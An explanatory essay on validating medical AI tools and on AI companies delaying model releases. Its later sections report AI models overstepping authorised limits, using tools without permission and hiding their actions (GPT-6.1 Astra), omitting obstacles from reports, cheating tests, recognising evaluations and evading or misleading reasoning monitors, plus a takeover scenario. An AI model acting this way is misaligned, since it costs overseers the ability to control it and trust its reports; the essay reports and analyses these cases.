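About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often recognise the condition late. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells record-keeping software to more than half of US hospitals, released a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerted staff when the score was high. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before outsiders had properly evaluated it.

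In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They measured how often it gave a higher score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who didn't. Guessing would score 50%. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but the Michigan team found 63%. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%), although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. It caught only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors hadn't treated promptly, about one for every 38 patients it flagged.

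Epic had tested its sepsis model, but against a poor definition of sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the company identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so the test could count cases a doctor had already spotted as successful predictions.

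Nobody has shown that the model caused any patient deaths. Most of the patients it missed would have received ordinary care anyway, and the most likely harm is that staff wasted time on false alarms or learned to ignore them. But because the model gave so few useful alerts, hospitals would have lost little by waiting for an outside test.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust to its own patients. In February 2026, Wong, Currey and colleagues published the first outside test across several health systems, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which covered 227,091 hospital visits at four systems. The new version scored 82% to 92% on the same kind of measure, in line with Epic's own figures, compared with 65% to 84% for the old one. False alarms remained common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases,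 only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version of Epic's sepsis model, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still ran the old one. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) found in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* that the old version caught 14.7% of sepsis cases in two Texas emergency departments, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

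Since January 2025, US rules have required vendors of certified record software to tell users how they validated such tools, as Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains. In October 2026 the government adopted ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a rule that drops this requirement around the turn of the year. ONC argues that lighter requirements will give developers more time for customers' needs and increase competition. Dropping the requirement will also make it harder for a hospital to notice a problem like the one in Michigan before it buys a tool.

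### Whether hospital alerts prevent deaths

Wong, Currey and colleagues did not measure whether the new version saved lives. A 2026 preprint, *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, attempts to measure this for one health system. In the first four months that staff could see Epic's scores, 1.21% of inpatients died, compared with the 1.82% that a statistical model predicted without the tool. The death rate was a third lower than predicted, about the difference expected if the alerts had prevented every death involving sepsis. Sepsis was also less common in those months, so the patients may simply have been healthier.

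*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) searched five databases for studies that gave clinicians AI advice during real care and compared the results with a control group or an earlier period. It found nine. Four reported fewer deaths, but only one of those four was a randomised trial.

The largest of the four studies covered 19 American hospitals that introduced an alert for deteriorating patients at different times. Nurses at a remote centre reviewed the alert's scores. Deaths within 30 days of an alert were 16% lower than at hospitals still waiting for the system, or about three fewer deaths per 1,000 eligible patients. The study wasn't randomised, but the staggered start allowed a comparison between hospitals with and without the system, which a simultaneous launch would have made impossible.

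### Breast screening in Sweden

The strongest trial of medical AI so far, MASAI, took place within Sweden's public breast-screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In AI-supported screening, software scored each mammogram for risk, sent it to one or two radiologists depending on the score, and marked suspicious areas.

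Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the trial's final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are found after a clear screening result and before the next round, and tend to be more aggressive. The detection rates in the first row below come from earlier reports of the trial, which the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* summarises.

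| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers without more false alarms, and it cut radiologists' reading work by 44%. Screening with AI had 82 interval cancers, 12% fewer than the 93 without it, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 35% fewer to 18% more. This met the researchers' goal of showing that AI-supported screening was at most 20% worse on this measure.

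The number of extra detections probably overstates the benefit. AI-supported screening found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the additional cancers therefore would not have been diagnosed within two years without AI. Some would have grown and been found later, when they were harder to treat, and others might never have caused harm. According to the position paper, the benefit is real, because most of the extra cancers were small but invasive.

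The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, which would take many more years. It also tested one AI system in one country, with fairly experienced radiologists, as the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez notes in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026).

Almost five years passed between the trial's first enrolment and its final results, but a careful trial doesn't have to keep a useful tool from everyone while it runs. Half the women had AI-supported screening from the start, and many Swedish regions had already begun to adopt it when the results came out, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

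### An AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, where most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. In January 2025, Penda introduced a new version of AI Consult, a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o that checks a clinician's notes during the visit. It shows green if it finds no problem and yellow for moderate concerns. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert before continuing.

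*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the AI tool. Independent doctors who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when clinicians had it. Clinicians also seemed to learn from it, since the share of their visits that initially triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35%. But in follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Several of the researchers worked for OpenAI or Penda.

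The study wasn't designed to measure deaths, but iAfrica reports that two patients died during it and that both deaths might have been prevented if clinicians had followed the tool's alerts.

A randomised trial then tested whether patients did better with the tool. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, covers 9,691 patients enrolled at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. Half of the 103 clinical officers had the tool. Epocrates reports that their notes, diagnoses and treatment plans were better, but treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their patients and 2.0% of the other officers' patients. Hospitalisations and deaths were similar in both groups.

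The trial was too small to show that the tool makes no difference to patients. If the groups were about equal in size, the tool could plausibly lower the rate of treatment failure by as much as 0.4 percentage points or raise it by as much as 0.8, and the range is wider still because each clinician saw many patients. The data would fit a one-fifth reduction in treatment failures. Deaths are even rarer than treatment failures in primary care, so detecting a change in them would take a far larger trial.

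The tool clearly helped some patients. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a clinical officer credits it with helping her catch an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed. But although there were fewer recorded errors, patients' health didn't measurably improve within two weeks. The trial also tested an old model, GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. By the time the results came out in the summer of 2026, OpenAI had released much stronger models.

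### The regulator's two errors

A drug regulator can approve a harmful product or delay a helpful one. The painkiller Vioxx is a well-known example of a harmful approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 1999, and its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 after a trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues later estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

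Critics of the FDA often cite beta-blockers as an example of harmful delay. European doctors could prescribe several of these heart drugs years before American doctors could, partly because the FDA worried about tumours in animal tests. In 1981 a Norwegian trial gave one of them, timolol, to 945 people who had survived a heart attack, and a placebo to 939. In the timolol group 98 people died, compared with 152 in the placebo group. The FDA approved timolol for this use later that year.

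The pharmacologist William Wardell estimated in the 1970s that another beta-blocker, practolol, could save 10,000 American lives a year. But practolol turned out to damage some patients' eyes and scar their abdomens, and its maker withdrew it from general use in Britain. The FDA's caution delayed a valuable class of drugs, but it also kept a harmful drug off the American market.

The harm from delay is less visible because nobody can identify its victims. In the Norwegian trial, about 55 of the people who died on the placebo would probably have survived on timolol, but no doctor could say which 55. Vioxx users who had heart attacks could rarely prove that the drug was responsible, since heart attacks have many causes, but they knew what they had taken and could sue its maker and blame the regulator. Patients who die before a drug's approval rarely know that it might have saved them, and their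 families don't complain to the regulator.

### How deadliness should change the threshold

If both errors cost lives, the right balance between them should depend on the disease. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, make this argument by weighing each error by its probability and its cost:

expected cost = (1 − *w*) × *α* × *A* + *w* × *β* × *B*

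Here *w* is the share of candidate drugs that work, *α* is the chance of approving one that doesn't, and *β* is the chance of rejecting one that does. *A* and *B* are the losses from these two mistakes. For a trial of a given size, a regulator can lower *β* only by accepting a higher *α*. The usual limit for *α* is 2.5%.

Suppose a regulator judges 2,000 drugs, half of which work, and its trials have a 90% chance of detecting a working drug at the usual significance threshold. Approving a useless drug does 1 unit of harm. Rejecting a working one does 10 units if the disease is deadly and has no other treatment, and 0.1 units if the disease is mild.

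| Limit for *α* | Useless drugs approved | Working drugs rejected | Cost, deadly disease | Cost, mild disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 180 | 1,810 | 28 |
| 2.5% | 25 | 100 | 1,025 | 35 |
| 10% | 100 | 25 | 350 | 103 |
| 25% | 250 | 5 | 300 | 251 |

Of these four limits, 25% is best for the deadly disease and 1% for the mild one. An earlier working-paper version of the study uses American data on the burden of disease and puts the best limit for pancreatic cancer at 27.9%. For prostate cancer, which is much less deadly, the best limit is stricter than the usual 2.5%.

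Even at 27.9%, the regulator still runs the trial and only accepts weaker results from it. The argument also depends on who a mistake harms. A useless cancer drug mostly harms people who were already dying and chose to take it. A medical AI that could only give bad advice to such patients would deserve the same leniency, but one that could help somebody make a pathogen also endangers healthy people. If each wrong approval in the table counted as a loss of 1,000 instead of 1, the strictest limit would be best even for the deadly disease.

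### From release to lives saved

Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day measures the harm of delay only if AI brings medicine that reverses ageing. A system that discovers drugs would prevent far fewer deaths, and only years later, because each drug still has to go through trials.

Rentosertib shows how long that can take. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's biological target and design the molecule, which treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. Finding the candidate took 18 months, according to AJMC, and the first safety tests in people were complete 30 months after the project began. The next trial had 71 patients. PharmaShots' *Insilico Medicine Advances AI-Designed IPF Drug Rentosertib into P-III Trial* reports that after 12 weeks, lung capacity had risen by an average of 98 millilitres in the 18 patients on the highest dose and fallen by 20 millilitres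 in the placebo group.

The Phase 3 trial, the last large test before approval, will compare the drug with a placebo in about 320 patients over 52 weeks. The first patient received a dose in September 2026, and the lead investigator expects approval in three to four years if all goes well. By then, the process will have taken about ten years. If an AI had found the molecule in a single day, the process would have been at most 18 months shorter.

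Even if trials are long, a drug that enters them six months sooner also reaches patients six months sooner, provided every later step takes the same time. The gain shrinks when drugs have to queue for trials. If AI systems propose 20 good drugs a year and hospitals can start only ten trials, releasing an AI system earlier mostly lengthens the queue. Limited manufacturing capacity can cause the same problem. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days in January 2020 and won US authorisation that December, but supplies were so short that many American adults had to wait until spring for a dose.

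Many drugs also fail, and reaching a failure sooner saves few lives. Suppose that a disease kills 100,000 people a year, that an AI system finds a drug that would prevent a fifth of those deaths, and that the drug has a 50% chance of passing its trials. Releasing the system six months earlier would then save, on average,

100,000 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 5,000 lives

If queues absorbed two-thirds of the six months, the figure would be about 1,700. About 31 million people die of all causes in six months, so an AI system would have to find a great many such drugs before the total came close to the number advocates of speed cite.

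AI might also shorten the later steps. It could help researchers choose drugs that are less likely to fail, find suitable patients faster and plan production while trials are still running. Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports that Insilico is already skipping one stage of testing in China, but this comes from a decision to gather less evidence first, which makes the large trial riskier. The Covid-19 vaccines showed how fast trials can go when governments pay for them and infections are common. Trials for slow diseases are harder to speed up, because measuring how lung function changes over a year takes a full year.

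The better argument for early release is that some AI helps patients without any new drug. If the alert system in the 19 American hospitals really prevents three deaths per 1,000 eligible patients, a six-month delay across hospitals that treat a million such patients a year would result in about 1,500 more deaths. That estimate assumes all the hospitals could switch it on at once. Clinicians at Penda used the first version of AI Consult in only about 60% of visits, and the benefits of the second version grew after managers encouraged its use. Hospitals need time to test a tool on their own patients and to train staff to act on it. A developer can start that work with a few hospitals while it continues its other safety checks.

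## What happened when companies held models back

AI companies have mostly decided for themselves when to release a general-purpose model, whereas a drug company must show a regulator its trial results before selling a drug. A few times, AI companies have finished a model and kept it from the public. The record of those delays shows what the companies did with the time and whether rivals caught up.

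### GPT-2 and Anthropic's first chatbot

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue any text a user gave it, but released only a small version because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. OpenAI released larger versions in stages while it watched for misuse, and published the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Waiting longer would have achieved little, because two recent graduates had already published their own copy in August. They estimated that the computing time would cost about $50,000.

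GPT-2 wrote too poorly to do much of the harm that OpenAI feared. OpenAI had also meant the staged release as practice for more dangerous models, and it lost little by delaying because it had no product to sell and no close rival.

By the summer of 2022, Anthropic had trained an early version of its chatbot, Claude, but decided not to release it, partly because it feared starting a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and the race began anyway. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. Holding it back may have delayed the race by a few months, but it also let a competitor become the best-known company in the field. Amodei later said the decision was probably right, though not clearly so.

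### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model, and said it did not plan to make it generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any computer running OpenBSD, a system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

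Anthropic expected other developers, some of them possibly less careful, to build models with the same skills soon, and it wanted defenders to find and fix the flaws first. It gave the model to 11 large partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, and it offered them up to $100 million of free use. It wanted safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs before any wider release of such models, and it planned to test those safeguards on a less capable model.

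Anthropic already believed that Mythos Preview would be dangerous in the wrong hands, and it limited the release to users who could reduce that danger. In the trials that Guerreiro and colleagues recommend, by contrast, a small group of users helps the developer find out whether a system is harmful. The project resembles Karnofsky's proposal that careful developers should use their lead to strengthen defences. It could not stop a rival from launching a dangerous model, but it could reduce the number of flaws that model could exploit.

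### Flaws found and flaws fixed

On 22 May, Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model.

Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and often depends on volunteers. Repairs there were much slower.

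| Stage | Serious flaws in open-source projects |
|---|---|
| Found, by the model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people so far | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to the projects, some without a check | 530 |
| Fixed | 75 |

If the unchecked flaws were like the checked ones, about 3,900 of the 6,202 were real and serious, and the projects had fixed about 2% of them. By the company's count for the same day, 1,596 flaws of all severities had been reported to 281 projects, and 97 of those flaws had a known fix (quoted in Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*).

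Anthropic said the number was low because many reports were recent, some projects fix flaws without announcing it, and the people who maintain the software were overloaded. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

Companies repairing their own code went faster. In three weeks, they fixed more than 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model already on sale, though many of these flaws may have been minor. Still, once a model makes flaws easy to find, progress seems to depend mostly on how many people are free to fix them. The limited release therefore helped organisations with large engineering teams more than it helped volunteers, who needed more people as well as more time.

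In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier called the project a fantastic PR move, pointed out that almost none of the flaws had been fixed, and criticised Anthropic for asking people to trust it without seeing the details. He also denied that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models.

Anthropic defended withholding the details by saying that publishing unfixed flaws would help attackers. That is a good reason for secrecy in May, but a weaker one later. By convention, researchers wait to publish details until 90 days after finding a flaw, or about 45 days after a fix if that comes sooner. Garrity (2026), who tracks the project for the security company VulnCheck, found that Anthropic did not update its public list of flaws between 22 May and about the start of September. By then, the 90 days had passed for everything on the May list.

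### How long the head start lasted

Defenders keep their advantage only until attackers can use an equally good model. AISI, a British government institute, tests models on a 32-step simulated attack called "The Last Ones", which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Decoder, a news site, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts, about level with Mythos Preview.

AISI then found that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5, though with so few attempts the difference could easily be chance. The newer version also completed a second simulation that no model had solved before. Anthropic cited these results on 22 May, so OpenAI had roughly matched the original Mythos Preview within seven weeks of its announcement. Schneier was therefore partly right about how close the other models were, and Anthropic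 was right that they would soon catch up.

Seven weeks is a short time in computer security. If a project takes two weeks to write a fix and its users take another 45 days to install it, even a flaw that Anthropic reported on the first day would remain dangerous for about 59 days. Anthropic was still checking thousands of flaws after that.

Wider release followed quickly. On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was extending access to about 150 more organisations. On 9 June, it launched two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (Miller, 2026, *Anthropic's AI Models Face U.S. Government Export Controls After Launch*). Eighteen days before that launch, Anthropic had written that no company, itself included, had strong enough safeguards to release models like Mythos to the public. It may have finished better safeguards in the meantime, but the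 US government soon doubted them.

### The order on Claude Fable 5

On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to its Fable and Mythos models. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the order as an "is-informed" letter, which tells a specific company that it needs a licence. Governments normally use export law to control transfers of sensitive technology. Applying it to people who only use an AI model was unprecedented, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026).

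Anthropic switched off both models the same day. The order was not published, so the first public account of the government's reasons came from the company. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, officials were worried about jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safety controls.

The government first allowed access for specific trusted partners. On 30 June it withdrew the order completely (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, 2026). The security company Fluid Attacks reports that Fable 5 was available worldwide again from 1 July and that Mythos 5 returned for a group of American organisations. In October, Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals who use its most capable models, and moved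 the Glasswing partners into one of them.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 also reached the public in stages that summer. According to the blog AI Futures Notes, this was because the government restricted the model's public deployment. OpenAI's system card calls the first stage a preview, during which the company would continue testing and work closely with partners. Both accounts could be true, since a company can call a release a preview whether it chose the limits or the government imposed them. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 as highly capable in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but below its top level of concern for cybersecurity.

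The withdrawal was quick, but there is little evidence that it made anyone safer. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, other companies' models stayed on the market, and outsiders could not judge how serious the jailbreaks were. Nationality is also a poor guide to danger, because an American with a working jailbreak could do as much damage as a foreigner.

In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic supported letting the government block unsafe deployments, provided that the process was fair, transparent and set out in law. For a developer in a hurry, the order is also similar to what happened to Cruise, on a smaller scale. After Anthropic launched the model, outsiders reported a weakness, and the company lost 18 days of sales.

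### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had already said in August 2026 that it was delaying its new Astra model because of the model's "critical" cybersecurity abilities, according to TechSpot. It also said its own agents' attack on Hugging Face had made better safeguards more urgent. OpenAI paused its largest training run as well, without saying when it would resume, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

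OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might come to see Astra as the arrival of artificial general intelligence (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). OpenAI also claimed to be ahead of Anthropic, its main rival (The Next Web, *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*). OpenAI therefore believed it had a lead to protect when the next decision came.

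OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not do so because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. OpenAI's annual developer conference was the next day.

*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within the limits of what users had authorised, and the other whether it reported its own actions accurately. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that the model used outside tools and services in ways that went beyond its task, without asking permission, and tried to hide what it had or hadn't done.

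Each fault makes the other worse, since a user can undo an unauthorised action only after learning about it. The faults also undermined GPT-6.1's main selling point. OpenAI expected it to be much better than GPT-6 at working without human help, and a model needs to be more trustworthy when nobody is watching it.

The academics quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed the decision. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, thought it strange that anyone would debate it, since nobody asks whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. But he added that OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely the model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of Oxford warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed might not fix the underlying problem. Kutasov and colleagues'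 experiments at Anthropic had found that such training can fail to fix it.

Several of the academics also wanted someone other than OpenAI to make such decisions. Jackson (2026) made the same case at greater length in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*. He thought OpenAI deserved credit, but that it had strong financial reasons to decide differently, and that companies further behind, such as Google, SpaceXAI and Meta, had even stronger ones. He expected some people to dismiss the cancellation as a publicity stunt, but he doubted it was one, partly because investors seemed to be reacting badly to news about unsafe models.

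### The 50-day delay

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November, 50 days after the company confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1. The original plan was for October, so the delay was two and a half to seven weeks, depending on the intended day.

There is little sign that OpenAI lost much ground. Some users said on social media that they would switch to Anthropic, but such posts are weak evidence that they did. OpenAI also had other products to sell, including GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which it had launched the week before the cancellation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) documents an update to both on 7 October, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) introduced another model, GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October. Anthropic's newest models were also on the market by then, so customers who wanted to leave OpenAI had an alternative. Sales figures for those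 weeks would be better evidence than either company's list of releases.

A developer with fewer products might lose more from the same delay. The medical research company in the earlier example has one system and a rival expected to launch in about six months. If the rival could launch at any time, with an average wait of six months, it would have a 24% chance of launching within 50 days. In that time, general progress in testing would cut the company's residual risk only from 6.6% to about 5.7%. A delay that short is more useful when the developer has found a specific fault and has an idea of how to fix it.

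It is less clear whether OpenAI fixed the faults. The company had said it would build later GPT-6 models on the same base model as GPT-6.1, so GPT-6.2 is probably a retrained version of the model that failed. Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the new system card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

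GPT-6.2, the model that OpenAI released, was still worse than GPT-6 Astra in one kind of honest reporting, which was one of the two areas where GPT-6.1 had failed. The remaining problem may be much milder than GPT-6.1's, but outsiders would need GPT-6.1's scores on the same tests to know. GPT-6.2 did cheat least of the 20 models in Gray Swan's December comparison, a test that OpenAI did not run. But Mowshowitz argues that similar scores on old tests mean OpenAI is losing ground on safety, because more capable models need to meet a higher standard and are better at recognising tests.

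GPT-6.2 Astra was also more dangerous if misused. OpenAI rated its cybersecurity abilities as critical, and it was the first model the company had released that reached the "High" level for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI added stronger safeguards in response. After the delay, the company released a more powerful model whose alignment was mostly no better than that of the model it was already selling.

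### Comparing the delays

| Model | Time until wider release | What rivals did meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 9 months | Two graduates published a copy after 6 months |
| Anthropic's first Claude | About 7 months | OpenAI launched ChatGPT |
| Mythos Preview | 9 weeks, until Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 roughly matched it within 7 weeks |
| Fable 5 | 18 days | Rival models stayed on sale |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | 50 days, until GPT-6.2 | Anthropic offered newer models |

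In the first three cases, others reproduced the ability before the developer released it widely. This fits Bostrom's estimate that a leading developer has a few months to pause. It also suggests that if a developer waits a year for better tests, its rivals will launch first.

The cases are much weaker evidence on whether waiting was right. None of these models has caused a catastrophe since it or its successor was released, but there were only five releases. If each had carried a 45% risk of disaster, there would still be a 5% chance that all five went well.

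Nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April. Criminals could have used it to attack hospitals and banks, but thousands of other companies could also have used it to repair their own software, as Opus 4.7's customers were already doing. The effect of the limited release is the difference between that outcome and what actually happened, and the number of flaws the partners found measures only part of what actually happened.

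The companies' motives are uncertain too. Almost everything outsiders know about these decisions comes from the companies that made them, and caution can be good for business. Glasswing brought Anthropic a great deal of publicity and gave some of the world's largest technology companies access to its most expensive model. Anthropic's stated reasons may still be true, since a company can do something for safety and profit from it, but the case is a poor guide to what Anthropic would do if caution hurt its business. GPT-6.1 is better evidence, because OpenAI gave up a planned launch the day before a conference. The chatbot that Anthropic held back in 2022 is also better evidence, because the company probably lost its chance to be first.

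The list is also incomplete. A company that drops a model after bad test results has no need to tell anyone, and one that releases a model despite bad results has good reason to keep them private. Outsiders therefore mostly hear about delays that a company is willing to defend.

### When a model is withheld but still in use

Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally on 24 February, six weeks before it announced the model. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a July 2026 post on AI Futures Notes, a blog from the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, argues that such periods of internal use may be more dangerous than public releases.

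The argument concerns AI that could take control from people, either for its own ends or on behalf of a few humans. It starts when a company uses a new model for its own AI research. The model helps build a more capable successor, which helps build the next, until one is capable enough to take over. That system's goals depend heavily on the earlier model that built it, so if the earlier model had bad goals, a safety check before public release comes too late. In *AI 2027*, an AI that has fully automated research builds a misaligned successor in late 2027, and by December the leaders of the company and the government defer to it. The disaster the public would notice comes only in 2030.

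Holding back public release does not interrupt this sequence. It also leaves the public knowing less about what AI can do, so voters, journalists and governments have less time to respond. It concentrates the most powerful systems in a few companies and deprives outside researchers of better models to study and use. According to the post, a limited release to selected partners provides some of the benefits of public release but misses most of them. The post recommends that a company not delay public deployment unless it also slows development and internal use.

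The Fable order gives this some support. Anthropic had been discussing Mythos Preview with US officials since at least April, but the Commerce Department acted only when newer models went on sale. Public release seems to have focused the government's attention more than private briefings had. One case is weak evidence, though, and officials may have been reacting to the reported jailbreaks, which would have mattered less while only approved partners had access.

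The author describes the post as less polished than usual and says they could easily change their mind. One worry is that public release speeds up everyone's AI research. Rivals can use a released model for their own work or train their models on its outputs, which shortens the time before dangerous systems exist and reduces the leader's advantage. The author thinks this is plausibly the biggest downside of public deployment, but guesses that the benefits are larger. Delaying a public release might also make it politically easier to delay internal use later, in which case the delay could be worthwhile even if its direct effects were bad.

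The author also doesn't think a company could keep a dangerous system inside forever. The system might appear safe when it isn't, outmanoeuvre the people who want to contain it, or escape. Someone could steal it, and competition would create strong pressure to sell something so useful. In a footnote, the author therefore goes further than the main recommendation and suggests that companies release models nearly able to automate AI research to the public before using them for research.

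### The misuse objection

One objection to a public release is that it also helps criminals and terrorists. Although a misaligned model may be most dangerous inside the company, a model that can plan a cyberattack or help make a pathogen is most dangerous when anyone can use it. Anthropic said it held Mythos Preview back because of this risk.

AI Futures Notes argues that the effect of delaying a release depends on the time frame. Delay probably reduces misuse over the next few weeks or months. Over one to five years, the effect is unclear, because gradual releases teach society about the risks and give more defenders good tools. In the longer run, delay is probably harmful, because the worst weapons may come from future superintelligent systems, and how well society copes with those systems may depend on how well it handled earlier ones.

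The author judged that models like Mythos posed little risk of global catastrophe and would have released Mythos Preview soon after training. The figures from Glasswing make this view hard to accept in full. When Anthropic published its May update, open-source projects had fixed only about 2% of the serious flaws that the model had probably found, and a general release would have helped attackers find the rest. The resulting damage could have been severe, even if it fell short of a global catastrophe.

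The type of misuse also matters. Defenders can use the same model as attackers to find and fix software flaws, but nobody can make people immune to a new pathogen in two weeks. But a company can train a model to refuse most questions about dangerous biology without hindering many honest users, whereas security professionals need to ask the same questions as hackers. A developer might therefore release a model publicly with strict limits on biology and offer its full cybersecurity abilities only to approved defenders. Anthropic's levels of access for security professionals are one example.

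For the medical research company, the argument is mostly about what it does with its system while it waits. If it leaves the system unused, patients wait longer, but the delay doesn't make the next system more dangerous. If it lets the system design its own successor in the meantime, patients still wait, and the company takes on much of the risk that the delay was supposed to avoid.

### Staff who doubt that the models can be released

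By late November, people were openly worried about the gap between internal and public models. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates at the two companies. They told her that both had unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale, and that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. In internal tests, the models had been difficult or even impossible to control.

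According to the sources, the companies train models by rewarding them for passing tests, which also teaches the models to cheat. The sources also said that the most advanced models increasingly hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. One researcher expected that models smarter than humans would succeed in tricking people, and that many existing safety methods would then stop working.

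The employees disagreed about what to do. Some thought researchers could solve the problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. They also debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, the outcome AI Futures Notes had warned about. Some of the damage Mills lists, including the attack on Hugging Face, had already come from unreleased models. Some of the benefits had also come from unreleased models. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

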